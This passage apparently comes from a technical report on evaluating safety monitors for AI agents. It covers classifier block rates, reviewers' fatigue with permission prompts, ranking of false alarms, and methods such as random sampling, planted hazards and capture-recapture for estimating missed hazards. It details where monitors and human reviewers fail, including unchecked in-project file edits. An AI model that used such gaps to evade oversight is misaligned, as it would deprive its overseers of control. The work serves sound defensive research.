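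On the ambiguous tasks, the classifier blocked 19.0% of unsafe actions and 19.8% of safe ones. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so a refusal was almost no evidence that an action was unsafe. The rates varied widely by type of task. For job cancellations, the classifier blocked 47% of the unsafe actions and 11% of the safe ones, but for service restarts it blocked a larger share of the safe actions than of the unsafe ones. Part of the problem was that the system allows file edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unsafe. On the remaining 160 actions, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

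Ji and colleagues stress that their figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. A language model labelled the actions, and a person agreed with its labels on 44 of 50 actions.

OpenAI tested detection on synthetic cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions. It measured false alarms by counting how often the monitor refused actions that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been correct, since people also approve dangerous actions.

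### Reviewers who see too many alarms

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether people pay attention to the prompts, the company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once per session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

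Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but testers who click quickly may also have reached more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and might have been more careful if they had been. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result because it used the study to justify replacing the prompts with its classifier. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

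People also change their settings to avoid interruptions. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything.

These studies concern prompts that interrupt people at work, and a log reviewer may stay alert for longer. But the same effect could reverse the choice between requiring both monitors to agree and accepting an alarm from either. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of the hazards among the 409 alarms a month raised when both must agree, but only half of those among the 3,825 raised when either is enough. The reviewer would then find about 60 hazards under the first rule and about 49 under the second, even though the second flags many more hazards.

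To avoid overload, an operator can set the threshold according to how many alarms its staff can read, as *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* advises. This works only if the worst runs rank first by score. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, examined 510 alarms from agent safety monitors in four settings and found that 39.4% to 57.9% were false. True and false alarms had similar scores, so no threshold could separate them.

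Yan and colleagues therefore trained a separate program to rank the alarms, with likely false ones first. It learns from runs confirmed as safe and needs no labelled alarms. When reviewers could check only the first 5% of the ranking, the program found a third more false alarms than the best earlier method of this kind. Reviewers can start at the top of such a ranking to dismiss false alarms quickly, or at the bottom to look for hazards.

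### Estimating how many hazards the monitor missed

Missed hazards are likely to stay unnoticed, because nobody reads the runs without an alarm and no damage draws attention to them. At the Markov chain's rates, 5 of the airline's 8,737 runs without an alarm would be hazardous.

Collections of known hazards don't solve this, because they leave out actions that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to detect. Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. One test of OpenAI's code reviewer has the same limitation, because it includes only faults that people had already found.

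**Labelling a random sample.** The operator randomly picks runs that raised no alarm, and people judge whether each was hazardous. This assumes only that the sample is random and the labels are right, but it takes a lot of reading. If the airline's reviewers read 300 of the 8,737 runs and found no hazard, as many as 85 hazardous runs could remain at 95% confidence. The monitor's detection rate could then be as low as 53%. To rule out more than ten missed hazards, they would have to read about 2,100 runs and find none. They can reduce the work by sampling more heavily from runs that scored just below the threshold, if they weight the results to correct for it.

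The operator can test the monitor by inserting hazardous runs into the log and counting how many it flags. The result applies to real hazards only if they are as easy to detect as the planted ones. Mohammadi's step-checking judge, for example, caught most of the inserted faults but fewer than half of a real agent's faulty runs. Planted hazards can also test the people who read the alarms, as in Anthropic's study.

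Developers should keep some planted hazards out of tuning, because a monitor tuned to a known set will do better on that set than on other hazards. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs and shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which used them to improve its classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

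**Comparing two detectors.** Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, a method called capture-recapture. Suppose one detector finds 40 hazardous runs and another finds 30, all confirmed by a reader, and 20 runs are in both sets. The first detector found 20 of the second's 30, so its detection rate is about two thirds. If its 40 finds are two thirds of all the hazards, there are

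40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60.

Together the detectors found 50 different runs, so about 10 remain undiscovered. Because these numbers are small, the 95% interval for the total is wide, from about 50 to 70 runs.

The calculation assumes that each detector's chance of finding a run is independent of whether the other finds it. Usually some hazards are easier for both to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. In Anthropic's study, the true number of dangerous commands was 1,053. The testers caught 143, the classifier caught 937, and 137 of these were caught by both. Capture-recapture would estimate the total at 143 × 937 ÷ 137 = 978, which implies that both missed 35 commands. They actually missed 110.

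This error came from only a slight dependence between the classifier and the testers. The classifier caught 96% of the commands that testers refused and 88% of those they approved. Two detectors that work in different ways, such as a replayed policy guard and a language-model judge, are less likely to find the same cases than two judges built on similar models. Even then, the estimate omits any hazard that neither could detect, such as an unsafe order of events in a log that doesn't record when each operation finished.
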